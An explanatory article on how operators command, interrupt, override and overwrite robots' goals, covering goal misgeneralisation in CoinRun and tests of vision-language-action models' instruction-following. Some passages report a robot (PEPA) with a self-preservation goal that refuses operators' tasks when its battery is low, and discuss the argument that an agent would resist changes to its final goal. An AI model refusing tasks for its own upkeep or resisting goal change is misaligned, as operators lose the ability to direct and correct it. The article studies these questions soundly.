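# Can operators command or override the goals of a robot, and what limits overwriting them

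## Commanding, interrupting, overriding and overwriting a robot

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves in response to them. Factory arms have done this for decades in workspaces that engineers arrange to prevent anything unexpected. Delivery drones, self-driving cars and humanoid robots work in places that nobody has arranged for them, so they need autonomy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), defines autonomy as the capacity to perceive and to act in pursuit of objectives without direct guidance from outside. The operator, meaning the person or organisation entitled to direct or stop the robot, will still sometimes need to give it a new errand, interrupt it when a child runs underneath, or change how it works from then on.

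People use the word "control" for four different things an operator can do to a robot. *Commanding* a robot means giving it a new instruction through the input its makers provided for that purpose. *Overriding* it means replacing the actions its policy chose with others, without changing its goal. The policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns what the robot senses into what it does. *Interrupting* a robot means overriding it to stop it, pause it or make it safe. *Overwriting* means changing the goal itself, so that the robot afterwards pursues the new one unprompted.

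### The layers of a robot

A modern robot has several layers, and each kind of intervention acts on a different one. In many robots, the top layer is a planner, often a language model, that divides a task into subtasks. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a current example that converses with people, plans multi-step tasks and leaves movement to a separate lower-level model, called the policy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the two by their output: a planner selects skills or proposes subgoals, while a policy selects actions and can run without a planner.

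The planner and the policy usually communicate in plain language. In the scheme that *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) sets out, the planner writes an instruction, which the policy takes as input. The planner runs far less often than the policy because it needs more computation, so one instruction stays in force through many rounds of movement until a success detector or a fixed timer ends it, depending on the system. An operator who talks to the planner is therefore two steps away from the motors and may have to wait until the planner next runs.

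Below the policy, a fast motor controller turns target positions or speeds into electrical commands. In Gammelli and colleagues' example of a four-rotor drone, the flight-path planner updates about 10 times a second and the flight controller about 200 times.

A safety layer of circuits and simple programs sits outside all three and can cut or replace the motor commands regardless of the policy's output. For example, when an outside computer steers a drone running the PX4 autopilot, it must send at least two messages a second, according to PX4's *Offboard Mode* documentation. If the messages come more slowly, the autopilot leaves offboard mode after a timeout and tries to land or takes some other fallback action. This check catches a computer that has crashed, but not one that sends the wrong targets on time.

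These layers are roles, and one network can fill two of them. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, describes π0.5, a household robot model in which a single network writes out a subtask and then produces the movements for it. An operator of such a robot has no separate planner to command. The motor controller and the safety layer remain separate, which is important for stopping the robot.

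### Where a policy comes from

Imitation learning is one of the two main ways engineers train policies. A person performs the task, usually by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions at each moment. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, then adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until its actions match the recorded ones as closely as possible. The procedure includes no statement of the task's purpose. Its best-known weakness is covariate shift, a mismatch between the situations in the recordings and those the robot encounters in use. For example, a drone trained on flights in calm air drifts a little in a crosswind, and its camera then records the street from an angle that the training flights didn't cover. This makes its next action a little worse, and the errors compound.

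Reinforcement learning does without the demonstrator. The robot acts, a reward function returns a numerical score for the result, and the training procedure shifts the policy towards actions that lead to higher totals. Formally, the procedure looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Gammelli and colleagues write that the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". That is right as a description of what the engineers asked for. The same textbook warns that optimisation can exploit a reward function in ways nobody wanted, so a policy may end up pursuing something else. The outcome that a trained policy tends to bring about across changed circumstances, whether or not anyone intended it, is its *learned goal*, and the learned goal is what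 overwriting has to change. In practice engineers often mix the two methods. Kadam and Parsa report on a training scheme called RECAP that combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by experts. Its makers applied it to laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly, and on the hardest of these jobs it more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

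Many current policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Engineers start from a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and train it further to put out robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) makes two inputs part of the definition, images and a written instruction. Robot arms usually add a third, the readings of the robot's own joints. The output is normally an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out before the model takes in a new image. Written with symbols close to those of Kadam and Parsa, a VLA is

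$$\pi_\theta(A_t \mid I_t, \ell_t, q_t)$$

that is, a rule with parameters $\theta$ that gives the probability of each possible chunk $A_t$, given the images $I_t$, the instruction $\ell_t$ and the state of the body $q_t$.

Chunks let a model control a robot that needs motor targets faster than the model can compute. Robots commonly need new targets tens or hundreds of times a second, while OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, computes about six times a second on one high-end consumer graphics card. But chunks also delay the response to new instructions. A chunk of fifty movements at 50 a second fixes what the robot does for a full second, and an instruction that arrives during that second has to wait. Newer methods compute the next chunk while the current one is still running, which removes the pauses between chunks, but the movements due before the new chunk is ready stay fixed.

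The formula also separates the four operations. A command changes $\ell_t$. An override leaves the policy's computation alone and replaces $A_t$ before it reaches the motors. An interruption replaces $A_t$ with an action that stops or secures the machine. Overwriting has to change $\theta$, since everything the network has learned is stored there, but engineers can also change $\theta$ without changing the learned goal much.

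### Four operations on one drone

A hypothetical delivery drone with four rotors has a language model as its planner, which reads orders and issues subtasks such as "fly to 14 Mill Lane". Its policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA) that turns camera images and the current subtask into target speeds. An autopilot like PX4 turns those speeds into motor commands and contains the safety functions. The company trained the policy with a reward for fast delivery, and the drone has learned to fly in straight lines over people's roofs.

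Halfway through a flight, the customer asks for the parcel to go to her office instead of her house, and the dispatcher sends the new address. This command goes to the planner, which issues a new subtask, and the drone turns. The command changes the drone's destination, but not what the drone tends to bring about over hundreds of jobs, which is fast delivery to whatever address the order names. Many people would still call the new destination a new goal. The address has no further effect once the parcel is delivered.

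Then a rescue helicopter comes into the area and the dispatcher presses pause, which makes the drone hover. This interruption acts on the autopilot and doesn't involve the planner or the policy. PX4's *Flight Modes (Multicopter)* lists other ways to end a flight early: the aircraft can land where it is, or climb to a safe altitude, fly a clear path home and land there. There is also a kill switch, which stops all motor outputs at once. According to PX4's *Flight Modes* page, "the vehicle will crash", though a crash may sometimes be better than letting the flight continue. So halting a machine doesn't always make it safe. A safe state is a condition in which a stopped machine can remain without causing harm. A wheeled robot on level ground is usually in a safe state as soon as its motors stop, but a drone 60 metres up is not. A hovering drone is in one only until its battery runs low. The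 pause doesn't change the goal, so when the dispatcher ends it, the drone sets off again over the same roofs.

The dispatcher could also have typed "stop" into the order system. That would have been a command, because the word would have gone to the planner and worked only if the planner and the policy responded to it properly. Whether something is an interruption depends on the path it takes through the machine, not on its wording.

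Near the office a crane blocks the approach, and a human pilot takes over with a remote control. This is a full override, because the pilot's stick movements replace the policy's output, while the motor controller still keeps the aircraft level. In PX4's autonomous modes for drones of this type, moving the sticks hands control to the pilot by default. When the pilot lets go, the drone has the same goal as before and the pilot's influence ends, unless the company later trains the policy on the flight. Gammelli and colleagues describe training schemes in which an expert takes control when the policy is likely to err, and the engineers add the expert's actions to the training data. If the company does this with the pilot's flights, it can use data from the override to overwrite the policy.

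Finally, residents complain about the noise, and the company wants its drones to follow the river. The engineers add a penalty for every second spent above a house, train the policy further and load the new parameters. This changes the policy itself and, if it works, the drone's goal, so the drone follows the river on every job without being told to. A dispatcher who added "follow the river" to every order might get the same flight path, but the drone would fly over houses again the first time someone forgot the instruction. With an older drone whose route planner was a hand-written program, an engineer could have made the change by editing one number, the penalty for flying over a house. A VLA has no such number. Most recent ones have between 3 and 7 billion parameters, with no label showing which of them produce a preference for straight lines.

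### What "reliably" has to mean

Saying that an operator can reliably command, interrupt, override or overwrite a robot leaves out how often it works, in which situations, how quickly, and against what opposition.

How often a stop signal works is the easiest thing to measure about it, but people tend to overrate a clean record. If a stop signal has worked in 200 trials out of 200, we can rule out only failure rates above about 1.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a fleet that receives a thousand stop signals a day would miss about fifteen of them.

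A success rate also applies only to the kinds of situations in which it was measured. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect scores on standard tests fail after small changes to the scene, roughly as one would expect from covariate shift. This matters most for interruption, because operators mostly want to stop a robot when something unusual is happening, and tests cover unusual situations worst.

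The acceptable delay depends on the operation. A new address can take several seconds to work without causing a problem. But a drone flying at 15 metres a second travels 15 metres if it finishes a one-second chunk before responding, which may be too far for a stop command. Kadam and Parsa also describe a ground robot whose VLA runs on a distant workstation and which copes with connection delays of up to six seconds. An instruction sent through that workstation could therefore arrive six seconds late even when everything is working normally.

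An operator's command may be opposed by a gust of wind, a jammed radio, a thief with a transmitter or another part of the robot. An older version of the PX4 documentation gives two examples of the last kind. Moving the sticks does not take over a multi-rotor drone while it is handling a critically low battery, and it has no effect on a fixed-wing aircraft in autonomous flight. In both cases the designers ranked something above the pilot's stick input. A harder case, covered in a formal literature on interruption, is a policy that training has pushed towards avoiding being stopped.

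Success at one operation is evidence about another only as far as the two share parts. When the drone turns towards the office, the company learns that the radio link works and that the planner and policy respond properly to an address, but not whether the kill switch is wired correctly. Similarly, a kill switch that has cut the motors in every test is no evidence of how the drone handles addresses or roofs. Even within the instruction channel, one success may not predict another. In simulated trials reported in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the instruction given to two robot models determined which task the arm carried out but not whether it started moving. Failure carries over more easily than success, because one dead radio can disable the new address, the pause button and the pilot's sticks together.

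People commanded, interrupted, overrode and overwrote animals long before there were robots. A shepherd whistles to a dog, grabs its collar, lifts it over a stile, and over many generations breeds dogs that herd without being told. But the dog also has goals that evolution gave it and no shepherd chose, and these make it resist both the whistle and the collar. A robot's goals come from training that people designed. Does that make controlling a robot different in kind from controlling an animal, or only easier? And which of the four operations can an operator rely on, once frequency, situation, time and opposition are specified?

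## What it is for a robot or an animal to have a goal

People use the word "goal" for at least five things, and whether a dog's goals make it harder to control than a robot depends partly on which one is meant. A goal can be the *designer's aim*, which is what a machine's makers hoped it would do; the *reward function* used to score it in training; the operator's *current instruction*; or the *learned goal*, which is the outcome it tends towards after training. Some biologists and philosophers reserve the word for an *end of its own*, something that matters to the system itself and not just to the people who built it or use it.

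In a machine that works well, these mostly agree, so nobody needs to say which one they mean. Three simple cases where they differ are a thermostat, a cleaning robot that drives to its charger when its battery falls below 20 per cent, and a neural network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin.

| | Thermostat | Charger-seeking robot | CoinRun agent |
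|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's aim | a comfortable room | a robot that is ready for work | a player that collects coins |
| Reward function | none | none, if an engineer wrote the charging rule | 10 points for the coin, 0 for anything else |
| Current instruction | the temperature on the dial | "clean the hall" | none |
| Outcome it tends towards | that temperature at its own sensor | a charged battery and a clean hall | the right-hand end of the level |
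| End of its own | none | arguably, staying charged | none |

If someone puts a lamp next to the thermostat, the heating switches off and the room goes cold. The device is working and the instruction hasn't changed, but the designer's aim has failed because the thermostat holds the reading at its sensor steady rather than the temperature of the room.

The cleaning robot looks more like an animal. It stops work when its battery falls to 20 per cent, finds a way round the furniture to the charger and then returns to the hall. But an engineer wrote that rule and can change the threshold to 5 per cent or delete it. If the robot never reaches the charger, it stands in the hall with a flat battery until somebody plugs it in, perhaps a month later, and then works as before, whereas an animal that went without food for that long would probably be dead.

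### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of a policy that keeps its skills in new circumstances but pursues the wrong outcome. In its version of CoinRun, the character starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall, and a program varied the levels enough that the network could not simply memorise a route. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the enemies but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

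This is *goal misgeneralisation*. It differs from incompetence, in which the character would have died or got stuck, and from a badly written reward function. CoinRun rewarded only getting the coin, as its designers intended. But on every training level, "go right" earned the same score as "get the coin", and it was apparently easier to learn.

A success rate can hide the fact that an agent isn't pursuing the intended goal. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels with random placement, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The standard agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right past it, so the small difference may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

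Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a theorem about how a wrong goal can survive training. Applied to CoinRun, it runs roughly as follows. Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1, and that a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels have the coin somewhere other than the far right. A policy that always runs right loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each of the unusual ones, so its average score is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. Training never finds the exact optimum. If it settles for any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and

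$$\alpha \le \varepsilon,$$

then the policy that ignores the coin is good enough to pass.

The theorem shows that this can happen, not that it will. Langosco and colleagues found that random placement in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the outcome. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find it anywhere. But somebody has to think of moving the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hand this job to a second program, which looks for the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable score. If $V(\pi,\theta)$ is the score of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ and $V^*(\theta)$ the best score possible there, training then aims for

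$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\,\bigl[V^*(\theta)-V(\pi,\theta)\bigr].$$

A policy that ignores the coin does badly because the second program will keep moving the coin away from the wall. With ideal training, this rules out goal misgeneralisation on any level the program can generate. Existing methods reduced it in grid-world mazes but did not always eliminate it. They also need a reward function that is correct in unusual cases, which a robot's designers may not have considered.

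### Whether the goal is in the machine or in the description

To test whether the CoinRun agent's goal was to reach the wall at the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, so "go right" describes its policy better than "go to the wall". Before this test, the two descriptions had fitted equally well. The same training run also produced a second network with a different wrong goal. This network, the critic, estimates how much reward lies ahead. It gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin there made no discernible difference to those values.

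How can anyone tell that a policy has a goal at all, rather than a set of habits? Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that the agent takes:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

One sum covers possible goals $R$, and the other covers possible fixed rules $d$ for choosing moves. The weight that the observer gives each candidate beforehand is $\eta$. If the goals explain the path better than the rules do, the policy counts as goal-directed. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was an agent when it reliably walked to its target's former location. It gave 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds, and its result depends on which goals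 the observer thought to include.

Biologists have argued over the same difficulty for decades. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, asks whether goals are objective features of organisms or something that people project onto them. The philosopher Ernest Nagel defined goals by behaviour. On his account, a system has a goal if it reaches the same end by different routes and corrects for disturbances. Okasha thinks such definitions have failed. They struggle to exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, and behaviour alone doesn't settle which of several ends is the goal. Plankton, for example, move up and down in the water each day in response to light, but natural selection probably favoured this movement for a benefit that goes with light, such as avoiding predators, much as an agent can learn to run right when its designers rewarded it for collecting coins.

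Okasha's best candidate for an objective goal is an inner state that represents the end and helps to produce the behaviour. To look for evidence of such a state, the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed making a food unattractive to a rat that had learned to press a lever for it. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting from habit. Experiments have also shown that *Portia* spiders follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view when they make long detours towards their prey, although they seem to plan the route beforehand. The CoinRun agent may be more like the spider, and no one has shown otherwise.

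An operator can often leave this question open, because a learned goal as defined here is a tendency in behaviour, whatever produces it. But an operator who judges goals by behaviour faces Okasha's objection to Nagel. No finite set of tests can identify a single goal, so if a robot behaves well for a month after its goal is overwritten, it may have the intended goal or a different one that has so far produced the same behaviour.

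### The argument that artificial goals are always replaceable

An end of its own may seem to be what separates the dog from the robot. The thought leads to a simple argument that an operator can always overwrite a machine's goal:

1. An organism's goals arise from keeping itself alive.
2. An artificial system's goals come from outside, because people impose them.
3. What people imposed from outside, people can replace from outside.
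4. So people can replace an artificial system's goals at will.

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger defends the claims about organisms and artificial systems, but his aim is to show that machines are not true agents, not to reassure anyone about control. His paper *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) argues that having goals is rooted in *autopoiesis*, or self-manufacture. A living cell makes its own proteins, nucleic acids and lipids. These fold and assemble correctly only in a tightly regulated internal environment, which depends on a membrane and transport proteins that the cell also made. Each constraint on the cell's chemistry is produced by other constraints and helps to produce at least one more. Jaeger calls this circular dependence *organisational closure*. A cell dies if it fails to maintain this closure, so its primary goal is to go on existing, and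 "nobody told it to do so".

Jaeger calls this the constitutive dimension of being an agent. The interactive dimension is acting suitably in an environment, as a bacterium does when it swims towards food. In *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells*, Shirt-Ediss (2016) similarly distinguishes behavioural from constitutive autonomy. Self-driving cars and Mars rovers have behavioural autonomy because they adjust how they deal with their surroundings to pursue some agenda. Only organisms have constitutive autonomy, meaning they continually build and maintain their own bodies. Most of the complex molecules in a cell break down long before the organism dies, so the organism has to keep replacing them. A robot uses its energy to move a body that somebody else built and that would still be there if the robot did nothing.

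According to Jaeger, an algorithm always acts on someone's behalf. It may choose among several objectives without a person's involvement, but its goals are "ultimately always imposed from outside". He thinks putting the algorithm in a robot body doesn't change this, because the software remains separate from the hardware it runs on.

Two other writers draw a similar contrast from evolution. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that the word "goal" covers both the "non-negotiable, context-invariant drives" of evolved creatures and the narrow, context-dependent targets of software. A gene's future depends on what it does, but a deployed language model's propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. Drexler, in *The Resource Frame* (2026), notes that evolution selects whole organisms, which must survive to leave descendants, while machine learning selects parameters, designs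 and training methods for how well they perform tasks. A machine's other abilities are therefore not built on survival. Drexler accepts that machines can behave in goal-directed and even self-preserving ways, for instance because they learned from human writing, but argues that these learned patterns are easier to modify than an animal's foundational drives.

If Boudry and Drexler are right, a robot will not by default resist its operator the way a hungry or frightened animal does. But a robot's goal can be hard to replace even when the robot does not resist the change.

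### Goals that arise from staying alive

Jaeger's account explains why an organism has goals at all better than it explains which goals it has. A sheepdog has an urge to herd because shepherds bred for it, though the urge does little to keep the dog alive. Jaeger allows for other exceptions, such as animals that sacrifice themselves for their relatives, and explains most of them by the benefit to shared genes. Langosco and colleagues note that people generally care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. Evolution produced these desires because they went together with reproduction, much as reaching the far right of the level went together with getting the coin.

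Some researchers would also dispute that goals begin with life. For Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, a goal at its most basic is a preferred state that a system steers towards. Goals vary in size, from a bacterium tracking the sugar around it to a person working for stable world food prices in the next century. On this view the thermostat has a tiny goal. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue in effect that this definition is too broad. A flame, a thermostat and a cell can all hold a steady state, but the thermostat's user sets its standard of success, while the cell's comes from its own organisation. They add that this difference alone does not separate every organism from every possible machine.

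The outcome of this dispute matters little to an operator, because the CoinRun agent still runs to the right even if only living things have ends of their own.

### Goals that nobody imposed

The claim that people impose a machine's goals can mean that people caused those goals or that people chose them. Nobody chose the CoinRun agent's goal, "go right". Boudry writes that AI systems don't "want" anything beyond what people have programmed into them. That is false of the CoinRun agent if "want" refers to what the agent tends to bring about.

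In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that agents chose between objects mostly consistently, even though training had given them no reason to prefer one object to the other in most pairs. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents had a second target in a later stage of training. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 possible pairs from a set of 24, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 attempts per pair. They gave every object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores set the probability of choosing one over the other. Scores from some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the rest. Shape usually affected the choice more than colour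 did, although no designer had asked for this.

These are small networks in toy mazes, and a household robot's preferences may be more or less orderly than theirs, but the result shows that training can produce a whole ranking of outcomes that nobody wrote down. Jaeger could answer that the preferences still came from outside, because people built the mazes and set the rewards. That is true, but the rest of the argument depends on "from outside" meaning that an engineer chose the goal and wrote it down, and so knows what it is and where to find it. An engineer who merely caused a goal may not know either of these things.

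Engineers can also build robots that generate their own goals, including goals of self-maintenance. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PEPA*, did this with a four-legged robot on wheels that has an arm for pressing lift buttons. Once a day, a large language model reviews the robot's records, writes goals for the next day and adjusts the reward function. The robot weighs these goals against requests from users. In an office building, it went to charge itself to meet a self-preservation goal. The researchers studied longer-term survival in a simulator, using five different personalities. All five ran out of battery on the first day, but by the third day all five lasted 24 hours with at least 72 per cent of their charge left. By then, the "working" personality had a rule to refuse tasks on other floors when its energy was too low.

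When that rule applies to an operator's request, the operator is dealing with a goal that no person wrote. The robot still lacks constitutive autonomy, because it doesn't build its own body and a flat battery doesn't destroy it. Its whole personality depends on three sentences supplied by the user, and different sentences produced clearly different behaviour. This robot's self-maintaining drive is therefore probably easier to change than the CoinRun agent's tendency to run right, even though the drive looks far more like an animal's.

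### Where a goal came from and how hard it is to change

That comparison already counts against the claim that people can replace whatever they imposed, and so do many everyday examples. A child's accent comes entirely from other people, but few adults can lose theirs by deciding to. Breeders gave the sheepdog its urge to herd, but its owner can't remove it. People can also override goals that nobody imposed. Hunger is about as internal as a goal can be, yet a drug can suppress it, and researchers have steered animals more directly with electrodes.

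How hard a goal is to replace depends on whether the operator has access to whatever stores it, a method that changes it without damaging much else, and some way to check the result. A thermostat's dial meets all three conditions, and so does the number in the cleaning robot's charging rule. Anyone with the CoinRun agent's file can change any parameter, but, as with the delivery drone's network, no parameter is labelled "go right". Langosco and colleagues got better behaviour by training new agents with randomly placed coins, which doesn't show that the same training would correct an existing agent. In Brown and Young's two-stage agents, preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. How well retraining works on larger policies has to be tested by experiment, since it can't be inferred from the goal's origin.

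The argument is right that an operator can delete a robot's policy and load a completely different one, which nobody can do to a dog. If "replaceable" means only this, artificial goals are replaceable wherever the operator has access to the machine and another policy to load. But a delivery company that wants its drones to follow the river also wants them to keep their skill at landing in gardens. It also has to find or train a policy with the right goal, and a newly trained policy may misgeneralise as the old one did. Replacing a goal "at will" means being able to install a particular new goal on request, which requires much more than being able to erase the old one.

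### Whether a machine could revise its own final goal

Many writers on advanced AI hold that a rational machine would never choose to change its own final goal, the one that all its other goals serve. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls their reasoning the finality argument. A rational agent judges every possible action by its current final goal. Giving up that goal would nearly always make the goal less likely to be achieved, so the agent won't choose to give it up. If this is right, a machine will keep its final goal, good or bad, however intelligent it becomes. The argument concerns only the agent's own choices, so it doesn't show that an operator couldn't change the goal. But it suggests one reason an agent might try to prevent the change, since keeping the goal is a means of achieving it.

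Totschnig objects that an agent's goal is not separate from its understanding of the world. A machine whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible might use up all the paper and all the people who could clip it. Whether the bent wires it makes would then still be paper clips depends on what the machine takes a paper clip to be, and that may change as it learns. Technical definitions only postpone the problem, because they rest on theories that may turn out to be wrong, as the theory of the aether did. So the machine's actions in pursuit of a goal can change even if the wording of the goal stays the same.

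Totschnig also argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would know that a goal needs some value to justify it, and would drop a goal that had none. He considers this incontrovertible, but it seems the weaker of his two points, because a machine could understand that a goal lacks a justification and still pursue it. People who learn that their taste for sugar is left over from times when food was scarce usually still like sugar. Totschnig would have to show that a machine's reasoning about values also governs its actions, and whether it does depends on the robot's design.

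Totschnig exempted the machines of 2020, whose understanding covered a single domain and stayed fixed while they worked. A self-driving car that knows only about traffic can't come to doubt the point of driving. Some robots now fit that description less well because their planners are language models with broad knowledge. The robot in *PEPA* also rewrites its own daily goals from experience. If an operator gives such a robot a new goal in words, the robot may interpret those words differently after another year of learning, so checking its interpretation only on the day of the change would not be enough.

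## Whether robots with learned policies follow instructions

Commanding interferes with the robot the least of the four operations, because it changes only the text that the policy receives. For commands to be dependable, the robot should wait for one, do only the task requested, and switch tasks when the operator asks for something else. Researchers tested all of these behaviors on vision-language-action models (VLAs) in 2025 and 2026. The results were very uneven, and much of the variation comes from what the training recordings contained.

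Most of the tests use LIBERO, a collection of simulated scenes in which a robot arm moves bowls, bottles and groceries. It has four suites of ten tasks each. LIBERO-Goal has a single kitchen layout in which all ten tasks are possible, such as turning on the stove or putting the wine bottle on the rack. In LIBERO-Object, each scene contains six objects, but the training recordings of that scene always show the arm fetching the same one. LIBERO-Spatial varies where the objects are placed, and LIBERO-Long has longer tasks. Twenty simulation steps equal one second. The better VLAs complete well over 90 per cent of the tasks in most suites when they get the usual instruction in the usual scene.

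### Starting without being asked

Jang and colleagues took 200 starting positions in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen and varied only the instruction. When the instruction was an empty string, all six policies they tested moved the arm in every episode. Five of them completed a task that nobody had requested, at rates from 30.5 per cent of episodes to 94.0 per cent for π0.5, the household robot model described earlier. The sixth, SmolVLA, rarely completed any task, but its gripper touched the stove first in 198 of the 200 episodes.

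Each policy had one or two default tasks. π0.5 most often put the bowl on the plate, while NVIDIA's own version of its GR00T N1.7 model most often put the bowl on top of the cabinet. The default stayed the same whether the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx". Two GR00T policies also received impossible requests such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". They started moving in all 400 episodes. One completed some other task in 61.0 per cent of its episodes, and the other did so in 73.0 per cent.

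The cause is the recordings that the policies learned to imitate. Each recording starts with an instruction and ends when the task is finished, and some engineers also delete the steps where the arm is still. The training data therefore contains no examples in which the correct output is no movement.

Jang and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" in front of every instruction. No policy ever held still. Three policies completed more unrequested tasks than before, and SmolVLA's success rate on ordinary instructions fell from 75.5 to 1.0 per cent. The networks apparently processed the sentence as part of a task description.

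The next remedy was a gate outside the policy. A small program requests two action chunks for the same camera image, one with the real instruction and one with an empty string. If the chunks differ by no more than the policy's ordinary random variation, the program holds the arm still because the instruction appears to have made no difference. This worked for five policies, wrongly blocking at most 5 per cent of real instructions. With π0.5, it blocked 22 per cent of real instructions and let through 34 per cent of the "xxx" episodes. Some of the wrongly blocked instructions named the task π0.5 tends to do anyway, putting the bowl on the plate, so it would move in much the same way with or without the instruction.

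The last remedy, *no-action fine-tuning*, changes the policy itself. Fine-tuning means training an existing network further, usually on a small set of recordings. The researchers replaced the instruction in about 15 per cent of the training samples with empty, neutral or random text, and set the correct output for those samples to no movement. They trained three policies this way, varying only the random seed. None of the three completed a task on such inputs, but only one kept the arm within 5 centimetres of where it started in most episodes, because small movements added up over the 15 seconds of an episode. The policies had learned to recognise text that wasn't an instruction, but not to check whether a task was possible. When the instruction named an object that wasn't in the kitchen, all three started moving every time and completed some other task in 66 to 70 per cent of episodes.

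An operator could prevent the robot from acting without an instruction by cutting the motor commands whenever the text field is empty. This would not help with a misheard sentence or a request for a cup that somebody has already put away, which seem more likely in a home.

### Choosing between tasks

When a policy is able to carry out an instruction, it may do so almost every time or almost never, depending on the scene. Jang and colleagues started the two GR00T policies in a position made for one LIBERO-Goal task but gave them the instruction for another. The policies completed the new task in 92.0 and 96.0 per cent of episodes, about as often as they completed the original one. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, ran the same kind of swap on OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, which completed the new task in 97 per cent of episodes.

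Tests on LIBERO-Object gave the opposite result. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept each scene fixed and asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. The four models they tested headed for the usual object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials and for the requested one in 0.5 to 13.0 per cent. Two of the models also ran on real robots in six scenes, where they went for the usual object in 80.8 and 94.2 per cent of trials.

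In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed why the suites differ by training a VLA with the instruction hidden, so that it had only the camera images to go on. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, it succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time, against 47.8 per cent for the same model with instructions. On LIBERO-Object it scored 99.6 per cent, slightly above the 98.8 per cent with instructions. On LIBERO-Goal it scored 9.8 per cent, against 97.4 per cent with instructions. The ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share one kitchen, so a policy that always completed one of them without knowing which was wanted would score about 10 per cent.

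Lian and colleagues express this with an inequality from information theory:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left-hand side measures how closely the actions $a$ depend on the instruction $\ell$ beyond what the image $v$ already reveals. The right-hand side is the uncertainty that remains about the instruction given the image. If every LIBERO-Object scene goes with one instruction, that uncertainty is zero, so the recorded actions show no dependence on the instruction that a network could learn. If ten equally common tasks take place in one kitchen, the uncertainty is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, and a network has to use the instruction to do well. *LangForce* adds a training term that favours actions from which the instruction could be inferred. This raised average success from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent on four simulated tasks whose scenes looked unlike the training images.

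Jiang and colleagues also found that the name of the requested object does not disappear inside the network. A simple classifier identified the object almost perfectly from the network's internal values. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the classifier read the positions where the instruction enters the network, and the word should be recoverable there. There is better evidence that the text has some effect, since replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success on LIBERO-Object from 98.2 to 64.9 per cent. The text influences how well the arm performs, though it seldom determines which object the arm goes to.

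Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found two shortcuts behind such failures. They tested six VLAs on five LIBERO-Object tasks, sometimes asking for a different object and sometimes moving the requested one. Three of the policies, including OpenVLA-OFT, took a *scene shortcut*, in which the arm went to the location of that scene's usual target regardless of the instruction. π0.5 and two related models mostly took an *instruction shortcut*, in which the arm went to where the named object had been during training. If someone moves the butter from that position and then asks such a robot for it, the arm goes to the old position and closes on whatever is there.

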